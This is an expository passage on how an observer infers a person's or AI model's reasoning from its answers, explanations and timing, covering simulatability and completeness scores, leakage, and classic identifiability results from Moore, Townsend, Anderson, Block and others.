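# Inferring another agent's reasoning from its visible outputs and predicting its answers to new problems

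## The task and how its success is measured

People often infer how someone reasons from what that person says and does, and use this to guess what the person will say next. A teacher does this with a pupil's wrong answers, and a card player with an opponent's bets. Psychologists use it as a research method. Machine learning researchers now apply the same method to AI models, whose internal computations are hard to read directly but whose answers and explanations are easy to collect.

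The target is the person or AI model under study, and the observer is the person, program or AI model that infers how the target reasons. The observer examines some of the target's outputs, builds a model of the target's reasoning, and tests that model by predicting the target's answers to held-out problems. A problem is held out if the observer did not use the target's answer to it when building the model. If the test included answers the observer had already seen, the observer could predict them from memory.

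It is possible to predict a target's answers without knowing the process that produces them. A shop assistant may know that a certain customer always turns down the first thing on offer and have no idea why. The usual measures all score prediction. It is harder to judge how much can be inferred about the process from a good score, and many of the disputes in this field are about this.

### What the observer gets to see

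At minimum, an observer has a list of the target's answers. Timing adds information, because a target that skips a step takes less time. With people, researchers can also collect a think-aloud report, which is a recording and transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. Many language models write a similar-looking step-by-step text before the answer, usually called a chain of thought. An after-the-fact explanation is an account the target gives after answering.

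The target writes reasoning text before it answers, so the text can influence the answer. An explanation written afterwards comes too late to do so, and the target may have made it fit the answer. Researchers call an explanation or reasoning text faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. An unfaithful one can still sound sensible and even help an observer predict the target's answers.

### A pupil who subtracts wrongly

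A pupil works two subtraction problems and writes 52 − 37 = 25 and 81 − 46 = 45. Both answers are exactly ten too high, which suggests a rule rather than carelessness. At least two faulty rules would produce them. Under the smaller-from-larger rule, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so 52 − 37 gives 7 − 2 = 5 in the units and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens. Under what we can call the free-borrowing rule, the pupil borrows ten for the units but does not reduce the tens, which gives 12 − 7 = 5 in the units and again 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens.

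| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller-from-larger | Free borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 81 − 46 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 63 − 29 (held out) | 34 | 46 | 44 |

The held-out problem separates the two rules, and it would also reveal a pupil who had only been careless and now gets 34. The first two problems did not separate the rules because of the digits they happened to use. When the lower unit digit exceeds the upper one by d, smaller-from-larger puts d in the units place and free borrowing puts 10 − d there. These are equal only when d is 5. Only five of the 45 pairs of unit digits that call for borrowing have that difference, so almost any other borrowing problem would have separated the rules.

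Suppose, though, that the whole test consisted of problems like 74 − 29 and 90 − 35, where the units digits again differ by five. An observer who had settled on the wrong rule would then score 100% despite misunderstanding the pupil's reasoning.

One spoken sentence from the pupil could replace the third problem. "I can't take seven from two, so I borrow" points to free borrowing, and "seven take away two is five" points to smaller-from-larger. This assumes that the pupil is describing what they did, not repeating what they remember the teacher saying. Timing might also help, since borrowing adds a step that smaller-from-larger never needs. Computers have assisted with this kind of diagnosis for decades. Brown and Van Lehn report that researchers used BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY to analyse the work of thousands of students.

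### Accuracy, baseline and ceiling

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out problems on which the observer's prediction matches the target's answer. If the pupil writes 46, then 46 is the correct prediction, even if it is the wrong answer to the problem. Accuracy means little on its own. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that a forecast that is right 55% of the time is a striking success for the movement of a stock price but very poor for the movement of the Earth.

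So accuracy needs a comparison from below. The baseline is the observer's accuracy without the evidence whose value is in question:

accuracy over baseline = accuracy with the evidence − accuracy without it

There is usually more than one possible baseline, and the choice can greatly affect how good a predictor looks. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a language model predicted how each of 1,052 American adults had answered 150 core questions of the General Social Survey, a standard survey of attitudes in the United States. Random guessing was right 35% of the time. Always naming the sample's most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, was right 59.3% of the time. The model, given a long interview with the person and their other survey answers, was right 72.8% of the time. That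 is almost 38 points better than guessing and 13.5 points better than the most common answer. Most of the gain over guessing comes from knowledge of Americans in general.

Accuracy also needs a comparison from above. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible, given that the target does not always repeat its own answers. When Park and colleagues put the same questions to the same people two weeks later, the people agreed with their earlier selves 79.5% of the time, so nobody should expect a prediction of 100%. With a lower and an upper anchor, one can state how far along the observer has come:

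scaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

An accuracy of 75% covers 25/35, or 71%, of the distance from a chance level of 50% to a ceiling of 85%. Both anchors should be stated with any such figure, because changing either one changes the result. In the survey above, the language model covers 85% of the distance from random guessing to the people's own consistency, but 67% if the starting point is the most common answer. Some writers simply divide accuracy by the ceiling, which would give the model in the survey 92%. This inflates scores, since random guessing would already get 44%.

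*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can predict a particular person's views on public policy. Its overall score is scaled similarly, with 0 representing random guessing and 100 representing how well people agree with their own earlier answers when retested after two weeks.

Economists arrived at the same formula from the side of errors. Fudenberg and colleagues define the completeness of a model as

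completeness = (error of a naive rule − error of the model) / (error of the naive rule − error of the best possible rule)

The accuracies of 50%, 75% and 85% above correspond to errors of 50%, 25% and 15%, which again give a completeness of 25/35. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes completeness as the fraction of the gap between a worst case and a best case that the model closes. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose among gambles, had a mean squared error of 67.38 in predicting how much money people thought various lotteries were worth. That number is hard for an outsider to interpret and might look bad, but the theory was 95% complete. The best model tested for how people imitate a random sequence was only 24% complete.

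A method called table lookup estimates the best possible rule by collecting many answers to each distinct problem and predicting the answer that does best for that problem. This works for a population, but a single person will rarely answer one question often enough, so studies of individuals use a retest instead. The best possible rule also depends on what information is available. A rule based only on the arithmetic problem can do no better than predict the most common answer in the class. Adding information about which pupil is answering raises the highest accuracy a rule can reach.

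### What an explanation adds

Often the evidence in question is an explanation. Researchers say that a target is simulatable to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and they measure the value of an explanation by comparing two runs of the same test:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the observer sees a problem, the target's answer to it, and a related new problem, and predicts the target's answer to the new one. It then predicts again with the target's explanation of the original answer added. The baseline therefore already includes whatever the original answer reveals, and only what the explanation adds counts as gain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses the same two phases for questions about a passage of text.

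*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested human observers in two rounds. Students first saw 16 examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs and predicted its output on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. Observers learn a lot from examples even without explanations, so if researchers skipped the first round, they would attribute all of that learning to the explanations.

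A gain of six points is worth more when little room is left. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the largest improvement still possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 6 out of a possible 20 points, or 30%. A rise from 50% to 56% gives only 12%. A score of 100% means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0% means that they did not help, and a negative score means that they made the observer's predictions worse. The same researchers acknowledge that the score becomes noisy when the baseline leaves little room for improvement. At a baseline of 95%, a single point of accuracy, which might be luck, changes the normalized gain by 20 points.

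### Scoring probabilities, and the price of flexibility

Accuracy gives a confident prediction the same score as a hesitant one. An observer of the subtracting pupil could instead assign probabilities to several answers, such as 70% to 46, 25% to 44 and 5% to 34. Held-out likelihood scores these probabilities. It is the product, over all the held-out problems, of the probability that the observer's model gave to the target's actual answer before seeing it (in practice researchers add up logarithms). Higher is better. A confident prediction raises the score if it is right and lowers it sharply if it is wrong. A single answer to which the model gave zero probability makes the whole product zero, so models of human reasoning normally leave some probability for slips.

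Data are often scarce, and problems set aside for testing cannot be used to fit the model. One remedy is cross-validation. Fudenberg and colleagues use the tenfold version, in which they divide the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has served as the test once.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a substitute that needs no held-out problems. It measures how badly the model fits the answers used to build it and adds a penalty for every adjustable parameter, because a model with enough parameters can fit anything, including the pupil's accidental errors. The penalty per parameter grows slowly with the number of answers, and the model with the lowest total is preferred. BIC is useful for choosing between two accounts of the same target, but it is still an estimate and doesn't show how well a model would predict answers to a new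 kind of problem. Testing on fresh data may make little difference for models with only a few parameters. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that economists have typically assessed such models on the data used to fit them and that testing on fresh data is not strictly necessary there.

Flexibility can also be measured directly. *Theory as data compression* (2026) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which depends on how well a model can be made to approximate artificial datasets. A theory of subtraction errors that could fit any pattern of errors, real or invented, would fit every real pupil's errors, so its fit would be no evidence that it captures anything about how pupils subtract.

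### Precision and generality

An explanation usually bears on some new problems and leaves others untouched. If a model is asked whether eagles can fly and answers "yes, because all birds can fly", a reader can infer what it will say about penguins and can infer nothing about submarines. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, build this into their measures. They generate new questions related to an explanation, discard those on which the explanation implies no answer (they call these unsimulatable), and compute two numbers on the rest:

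simulation precision = share of the remaining questions on which the answer inferred from the explanation matches the target's actual answer

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

Precision measures whether the expectations that an explanation creates about an agent's answers are correct, and generality measures how wide a range of questions those expectations cover. The range is wider when the questions are less similar to each other, where similarity can be word overlap or closeness of meaning as judged by a language model. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it bears on a more varied set of questions, but it is also less likely to be precise.

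To check the precision measure, Chen and colleagues took questions a model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does detect explanations this bad.

Annotators can disagree about what an explanation implies. One of the models explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought a reader could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the explanation shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed, since it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. The researchers settled on asking whether the explanation logically entails an answer, with ordinary common sense allowed. Agreement among annotators was still only moderate on one of the two tasks and fair on the other.

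Precision also has no baseline. On a yes-or-no question, an observer may guess the target's answer correctly without reading any explanation, and a precision of 80% does not show how often this happened. Mayne and colleagues designed their gain measure to address this problem. Precision also excludes questions on which the observer has no idea what the target would answer. Hase and Bansal instead made their observers answer every question, arguing that an explanation with a very narrow scope would otherwise look better than it is.

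### How new is a new problem?

A problem is held out if the observer has not seen the target's answer to it. Held-out problems may be similar to the ones the observer has studied or very different, and a high score means more when they are very different. Four grades of difference are worth distinguishing.

The mildest test uses another problem from the same task, such as 63 − 29 for the pupil. Hase and Bansal call the corresponding test of an AI model forward simulation, which means predicting the model's output for a given input.

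In the next kind of task, the observer knows what the target answered in one case and must predict what it would answer if some detail were different. For example, the observer sees that a pupil wrote 52 − 37 = 25 and must predict the pupil's answer to 53 − 37. A pupil who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column will write 24, and one who borrows without reducing the tens digit will write 26. The literature calls this counterfactual simulation. It is a good test of whether the observer knows which features matter to the target, but the size of the change has to be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues pair real records, such as those of patients, that differ in at most two features. They argue that always changing a single feature misses the way features act in combination. If the change is too large, the observer needs knowledge that the explanation did not supply. In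 an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. To predict whether the same model will say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. The explanation doesn't include that, so a wrong prediction would show little about the explanation's quality.

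Predicting answers in a new domain is a bigger step. The pupil might have to take 3 hours 40 minutes from 5 hours 20 minutes. The answer will be 2 hours 20 minutes if smaller-from-larger carries over, and 2 hours 40 minutes if free borrowing does. But neither may carry over, because the pupil may never have connected clocks with columns of digits. In HugAgent, Li and colleagues interview people about zoning, healthcare and surveillance, and test whether what a person said about one topic helps predict their views on another. To succeed, the observer must have found something more general than the person's opinion on one topic.

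In the most demanding grade, someone intervenes on the target's beliefs by telling it something new, and the observer predicts the answer it then gives. For example, a teacher might remind the pupil that a borrowed ten has to come from somewhere. The free-borrower may well switch from 44 to 34, while the pupil who never borrows could go on writing 46. The observer therefore needs to model how the target revises its rules, as well as the rules themselves. Li and colleagues ask, for instance, how a person's support for taller apartment buildings would change if new construction lowered rents by 10 to 15%.

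Most people's opinions do not move far, so a prediction can be close to the right answer without identifying who changes their mind. In HugAgent, a prediction of an opinion on a ten-point scale counts as accurate if it comes within two points. Always giving the most common response meets this sort of tolerance 58% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. The benchmark therefore also scores the direction of change. Correctly predicting whether the opinion moved at all has a weight of 0.3, and getting the direction right, in cases where it moved and the observer said it would, has a weight of 0.7. On this score, always giving the most common response earns 18% and random guessing earns 47%.

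### How a good score can mislead

An observer can predict well by solving the problems itself and assuming that the target is right. If only one in five of the pupil's test problems requires borrowing, someone who knows nothing about the pupil but does the sums correctly will match 80% of the answers. The difficulty grows as AI models improve, because anyone who knows the subject can predict nearly all the answers of a model that is rarely wrong. Hase and Bansal guard against this by balancing the test items so that the target is right on half of them. In a task with two possible answers, assuming that the target is right then yields 50% accuracy. It also helps to report the observer's accuracy on the target's errors separately, since knowledge of the subject alone gives the wrong prediction there.

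A less obvious version of the same problem can inflate the gain from an explanation. An explanation contains information about the question as well as the target, so it may make the observer better at answering the question itself. Hong and Roth tested for this by giving an observer one model's reasoning text and asking it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning text from Llama 3, an open model from Meta, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 percentage points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Roughly three quarters of the gain may therefore not have been specific to Llama. A swap of this kind seems to be the right control for any claim to have learned about an individual target. Mayne and colleagues also use one, with explanations from another model that had given the same answer, and Li and colleagues use interviews with a different person.

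Explanations can also give away the answer. If the observer has to predict the target's answer to the same problem that the explanation is about, an explanation such as "it must be exhaustion, because running too far is exhausting" leaves nothing to infer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, found that this is usually the case. In two well-known collections of explanations written by people, an observer that saw the explanation but not the question could name the answer about 85% of the time in one and 97% in the other. Their measure is meant to show what else an explanation contributes, though they do not regard such leakage as a fault.

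The observer, a language model, makes three predictions for each problem: from the problem and the explanation together, from the problem alone, and from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is correct, the item goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the non-leaking group. Within each group the researchers compute the ordinary simulatability gain. Then they average the two groups with equal weight, however many items each contains:

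leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises from 60% to 100% on those items but falls from 50% to 40% on the other ten. The plain gain is 35 points. The adjusted figure is the average of the two changes, +40 and −10, or 15 points, which better reflects the harm done by the explanations that did not state the answer. But because the two groups are weighted equally, half of the score depends on only 3% of the items when 97% leak. Sorting the items is also imprecise, because an observer choosing among three possible answers will sometimes guess correctly by luck, and that item then counts as leaking.

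A simpler safeguard is to test on problems other than the explained one, as Hase and Bansal, Chen and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues all do, but answers can still leak. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with their interview questions, yet the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions. An observer can predict these answers correctly by looking them up, which is a legitimate way to predict but isn't evidence that it understands how the person reasons.

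The last problem is that the target may be inconsistent. If the pupil borrows properly on some days and not on others, even an observer who understands the pupil perfectly will make wrong predictions, and a middling score may reflect the pupil's inconsistency more than the observer's ignorance. Mayne and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by having two models answer the same questions many times. They then calculated the score of an ideal observer that always predicts the model's most frequent answer. Its normalized gain would be 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other, so the 100% that the formula treats as attainable could not be reached for either.

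Researchers usually retest people only once, because people remember their answers and get bored. Li and colleagues used retests of 13 people to set their ceiling for inferring a person's current views at 84.8%. That sample is small, and a retest can also misstate the highest accuracy an observer could reach. If a target randomly gives one answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time, an observer who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. But two of the target's own answers will agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), because either may be the unusual one. An observer's accuracy can therefore exceed the target's agreement with itself, giving a scaled score above 100%, without any error in the experiment. Memory has the opposite effect, because people who repeat answers they remember look more consistent than they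 are.

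## What answers alone can and cannot reveal: theory

An observer who has only a target's answers may have too few of them to learn how it reasons. This was the case with the pupil's two possible faulty rules, which one more problem was enough to separate. But sometimes even the answers to every possible problem are not enough. Two processes are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, so an observer cannot tell from answers alone which one the target uses.

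Correct answers to subtraction problems, for example, don't show which method a pupil used. Many schools teach borrowing. To work out 52 − 37, the pupil takes a ten from the 5, leaving 4, and calculates 12 − 7 = 5 and 4 − 3 = 1. Other schools teach equal additions, in which the pupil adds ten to both numbers. The upper number gets ten extra units and the lower number's 3 becomes a 4, so the pupil calculates 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 4 = 1. Adding the same amount to both numbers leaves their difference unchanged, so this method, like borrowing, always gives the right answer. The obvious mistake, forgetting to adjust the tens, also gives the same answer under either method, because the pupil calculates 5 − 3 = 2 and writes 25.

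Whether two processes are equivalent depends on what the observer records. In 503 − 8, a pupil who borrows finds a zero in the tens column and has to go to the hundreds before writing anything. A pupil who uses equal additions can write 13 − 8 = 5 at once. Timing the pupils might reveal the difference, but their answers could not, because both methods give 495. Statisticians call a feature of a process identifiable from a kind of evidence if processes that differ in that feature always produce different evidence of that kind.

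### Machines with hidden states

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied a very simple version of this problem using finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its output depends on its state. Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about such a machine only by supplying inputs and watching outputs.

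A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a box with two buttons and a light. An experimenter presses the buttons for an hour and finds that button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states would behave like this. So would a larger machine that does something else when button 1 is pressed four times in a row, if the experimenter never tried that. Trying four presses would rule out only that machine, since another might need five. However long the experiment lasts, some larger machine would produce the same results and behave differently later.

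A bound on the number of states changes this. If two machines have at most n states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will expose the difference. An experimenter who knows that the box has at most five states, and who can reset it, needs to try only the 512 possible sequences of nine presses. With a bound of 20 states, trying every sequence would take about 550 billion runs. Nobody knows of a comparable bound for a pupil, so observers usually assume that the pupil's rule is fairly simple. This is reasonable, but they could still miss a pupil who subtracts correctly except when the upper number contains a zero.

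Even a complete series of tests identifies only the smallest machine that behaves in the observed way, because a machine with redundant states would pass the same tests.

Moore also found that asking one question can destroy the evidence that another would have revealed. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* gives his theorem: there is a machine in which every pair of states can be told apart by some experiment, yet no experiment determines which state the machine started in. Call three of its states A, B and C. If the first input is 0, A and C both lead to the same next state, and nothing afterwards can show which of them the machine started in. If the first input is 1, the same thing happens with A and B. The experimenter could identify the starting state with two copies of the machine in that state, by trying a different first input on each. Researchers can often do this with a language model by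 restarting it, but not with a pupil, who may learn from the first problem and approach the second differently.

### Why reaction times did not settle serial against parallel search

Timing can separate processes that give the same answers, but different processes can also produce the same timing. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg had people memorize a short list of items and then decide whether a test item was on it. Their reaction time rose almost linearly with the length of the list. Sternberg concluded that people search serially, checking one item after another, because it seemed that if they checked all the items in parallel, longer lists should not take proportionally longer.

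Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains why this inference fails. Suppose checking one item takes 40 milliseconds on average, with random variation, and a person must check the whole list before responding. The table shows the average time under three kinds of search. For the last two columns, I assume a common type of random variation in which a check is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has already taken.

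| Items | Serial | Parallel, shared capacity | Parallel, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

With unlimited capacity, the person processes each item at full speed, however many there are. The average search time still rises with the number of items, because the person has to wait for the slowest one, but each extra item adds less time than the one before. Sternberg's straight line was evidence against this kind of search. With shared capacity, the items share a fixed amount of processing, so whenever one finishes, the rest speed up. Items then finish every 40 milliseconds on average, as in serial search. Under these assumptions, shared-capacity search and serial search have the same distribution of finishing times.

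A straight rising line therefore shows that capacity is limited, but not whether the search is serial. A flat line is more informative because, under certain conditions, it is strong evidence of parallel search. Townsend complained that psychologists had known about the problem for twenty years but still treated rising lines as proof of serial search, often arguing that the serial account was simpler.

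He recommended experiments that slow down individual parts of the process. Suppose a task has two parts that take 300 milliseconds each, and the experimenter can add 100 milliseconds to either. If the parts run one after the other, the total rises from 600 to 700 with one delay and to 800 with both. If they run side by side and the person needs both results, the total rises from 300 to 400 with one delay and stays at 400 with both, because the delays overlap. Comparing all four combinations can therefore distinguish the two arrangements, provided that each manipulation affects only its intended part, which the experimenter has to defend separately.

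Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, list three properties that researchers have often confused with whether processing is serial or parallel: whether the search stops early, whether the items affect one another, and how much capacity there is.

### Trading representation against process

In the 1970s psychologists argued about whether someone imagining a letter has something like a picture in the mind or an abstract description of lines and angles. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour, including reaction times, could not settle this. A representation has no consequences for behaviour until a theory specifies processes that use it. Experiments therefore test a representation and a set of processes together, and a change in one can compensate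 for a change in the other.

His proof divides a theory into three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns that representation into another. Decoding, D, turns the result into a response. Now take a different form of representation, and let f be a translation into it from the original form that never gives two different representations the same translation. It is then possible to translate back, which we can write as f⁻¹. A rival theory can use these operations:

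- E* = apply E, then f
- T* = apply f⁻¹, then T, then f
- D* = apply f⁻¹, then D

When the three run in order, every f is followed by an f⁻¹ that undoes it. This leaves E, T and D, so the rival gives the same response as the original to every stimulus. It also goes through a matching series of internal steps, so it can reproduce the original's reaction times if each step takes as long as its counterpart.

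Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. In a picture theory, the person holds a grid of filled and empty cells and turns it a little at a time until the letter is upright. In a description theory, the person holds a list of lines and the letter's angle, and changes the angle a little at a time. In both theories, a greater tilt takes longer to correct. Changing the angle in the description has the same effect as turning the grid, so the person doesn't have to translate the description back into a grid at every step, as the general proof might suggest.

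Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusion. He objected, among other things, to the assumption that a reversible translation connects the two theories. If a description leaves out a detail that a picture preserves, no translation can restore it, and the theories will make different predictions about any task that depends on that detail. Anderson had stated the need for a reversible translation in his proof, so they disagreed about whether the theories under debate met this condition. Anderson thought they did, since a complete description could contain everything in a picture, but Hayes-Roth thought that important differences in performance remained.

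The general proof is also weak in how it matches reaction times. The rival theory may require translating, transforming and translating back in the time the original theory allows for one transformation. Anderson assumed these steps could happen fast enough, and argued that too little was known about the brain to rule this out. He accepted that simplicity, efficiency and physiological evidence could narrow the choice between theories, but thought only decisive physiological data could show whether mental images were pictures or descriptions. He still thought theories were worth building, because an experiment that refutes one also refutes all its equivalents.

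Zenon Pylyshyn, another critic of Anderson, required a theory to do more than match behaviour. Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same steps, built from the same basic operations. The borrowing and equal-additions methods of subtraction are only weakly equivalent.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains that an observer needs indirect evidence about what happens between input and output to choose between weakly equivalent theories. According to Pylyshyn, the main source is relative complexity evidence, which shows how much harder one problem is than another. A pupil who borrows should take longer to write the first digit for 503 − 8 than for 513 − 8, and a pupil who uses equal additions should not. But this prediction depends on which operations are basic. After enough practice,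 borrowing across a zero might become a single quick step, and the difference would disappear. Pylyshyn therefore wanted independent evidence about the basic operations, and required that they stay the same whatever the person knows or wants. If researchers could establish them, defenders of a rival theory could no longer assume whatever speed they needed to fit the evidence.

### Block's lookup table

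In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case of behavioural equivalence. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. The programmers might give the sensible party a consistent personality by writing the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

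The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. That process need not resemble a human one, and he was happy to call Martians intelligent if they behaved as we do but processed information very differently. He objected to a machine that only repeats what its programmers thought of. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

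Ben-Yami disagreed in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that whether the machine lacks intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. But an observer could be wrong about the machine's process whether or not it is intelligent. Someone who knew Aunt Bertha well might predict the machine's replies and explain them by her memories and opinions, when it was only searching a list.

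In practice, nobody could build the full table. If each of 30 remarks could be any of just 1,000 sentences, the table would have to cover 10⁹⁰ sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A limit on memory therefore rules it out, much as a limit on states ruled out some of Moore's machines. But a target could still memorise the answers to common problems and work out the rest, so observers still have reason to test unusual problems.

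### Preferences and mistakes

Behaviour also does not separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week. He may want money and overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy playing. He could even want to lose money and be bad at choosing how, though this is far-fetched.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treated behaviour as the product of two things:

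behaviour = planner(preferences)

A person's planner is whatever turns their preferences into actions, including any biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any preferences, some planner would turn those preferences into that behaviour. Observing a person in every possible situation would therefore not reveal their preferences, because any preferences, paired with a suitable planner, would account for everything the person did.

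Choosing the simplest pair does not help, because three unrealistic pairs each take little more space to describe than the behaviour itself. The first combines a perfect planner with a preference for doing exactly what the man does. The second combines a planner that ignores preferences with no preferences at all. The third combines a planner that always chooses the worst option with the reverse of the first pair's preferences. A realistic account has to include ordinary goals and particular biases, so it is unlikely to be simpler.

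To infer a target's goals, an observer needs assumptions that the behaviour does not supply. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, usually assumes that the target chooses well or makes only random mistakes. An observer might instead assume that people choose well when the options are simple and familiar, or that regret is a sign of a mistake. If a man regrets buying lottery tickets once he learns the odds, the assumption about regret supports the view that he wanted money. These assumptions matter to someone deciding whether to talk him out of buying another ticket, but not to someone who only wants to predict whether he will buy one next week.

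### How much evidence a claim about a process needs

The arguments so far concern what is possible in principle. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to calculate whether a given experiment can establish a claim about a process, and what resources that would take. The paper is a new preprint, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs and results.

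Their central quantity is the information distance, D*. Take a claim about a network, and consider all the mechanisms for which the claim would be false. Each trial of an experiment provides some evidence against each of these rivals, measured by the average logarithm of how much more probable the results are under the true mechanism. D* is the evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best possible way. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is above zero, certification is possible, and any procedure that is sure to succeed needs on average

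number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim. For a risk of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3.0. Suppose that a component is active in 80% of trials under the true mechanism and in 50% under its closest rival. Each trial then gives about 0.19 units of evidence, so certification takes about 16 trials at best. If the component is active equally often under both, the evidence per trial is zero and the experiment will never end.

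He and colleagues constructed two networks to show this. In one, four noisy units feed signals back to each other, while in the other, signals pass along a chain in one direction. When an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both networks produce each output with the same probability. But their integrated information, which measures how much the parts of a system influence one another as a whole, is 0.28 bits for the network with feedback and zero for the chain. Trials that record only input and output can never reveal this difference. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

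Looking inside does not always help this much. Four-unit networks whose integrated information differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical data when one unit was not recorded. In some larger networks with several hidden units, even long recordings could not distinguish the rival mechanisms, but setting one hidden unit to a chosen value could. A recording or intervention helps only if it reaches something on which the mechanisms differ.

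The researchers also looked for circuits in trained networks. A circuit is a small set of components that carry the information needed for a task. To test a set, they ran a network on two inputs that required different answers, copied the activity of those components from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of components for which this worked more than 90% of the time.

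Thirty small networks trained on the same task all reached 100% accuracy, but their circuits had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The researchers found similar differences in language models, where the components were attention heads, which move information between words. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while a smaller and a larger one each needed three.

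These results are weaker than the result for the constructed pair. Two models with equal accuracy on a task may not be behaviourally equivalent, because they may answer differently elsewhere. Circuit size also depends on the threshold the researchers set, so a small change in a network can alter the measured size. The results still show that high accuracy on a task does not determine which circuit a model uses.

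The same method can confirm claims about circuits as well as cast doubt on them. He et al. registered 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, along with the resources they expected each test to need, and certified 220. In 89% of these cases, the resources used fell within the predicted range. Most of the claims said that a certain number of attention heads was enough to carry the answer, which is much less than a full account of how the model reaches it.

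### What a glimpse of the intermediate steps adds

Evidence about a single intermediate step can therefore distinguish methods that no number of answers could tell apart. A pupil who works out 52 − 37 and mutters "four take away three" is probably borrowing, and one who mutters "five take away four" is probably using equal additions. But the pupil's words are evidence only if they depend on the method the pupil used. Nobody can observe that method as directly as He and colleagues could read a unit inside their network, where the only error was sensor error at a known rate.

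How much pupils' remarks reveal about their method depends on how closely the two are linked. If 90% of remarks describe the method the pupil is using and 10% describe the other method, one remark favours the method it describes by 9 to 1, and two independent remarks describing the same method favour it by 81 to 1. If only 60% describe the right method, one remark favours the method it describes by 3 to 2, and reaching a 5% risk of error takes about 37 remarks on average by the formula above. If pupils repeat what their teacher used to say, whichever method they use, the ratio is 1 to 1 and no number of remarks can help identify the method.

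The pupil's answers cannot show which of these cases applies, because both methods give the same answers. An observer needs another check, such as whether pupils who say they are borrowing also pause before writing the first digit of 503 − 8. The observer could also teach some pupils only borrowing and others only equal additions, and see whether their descriptions differ.

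## Models of single problem solvers built from their words and errors

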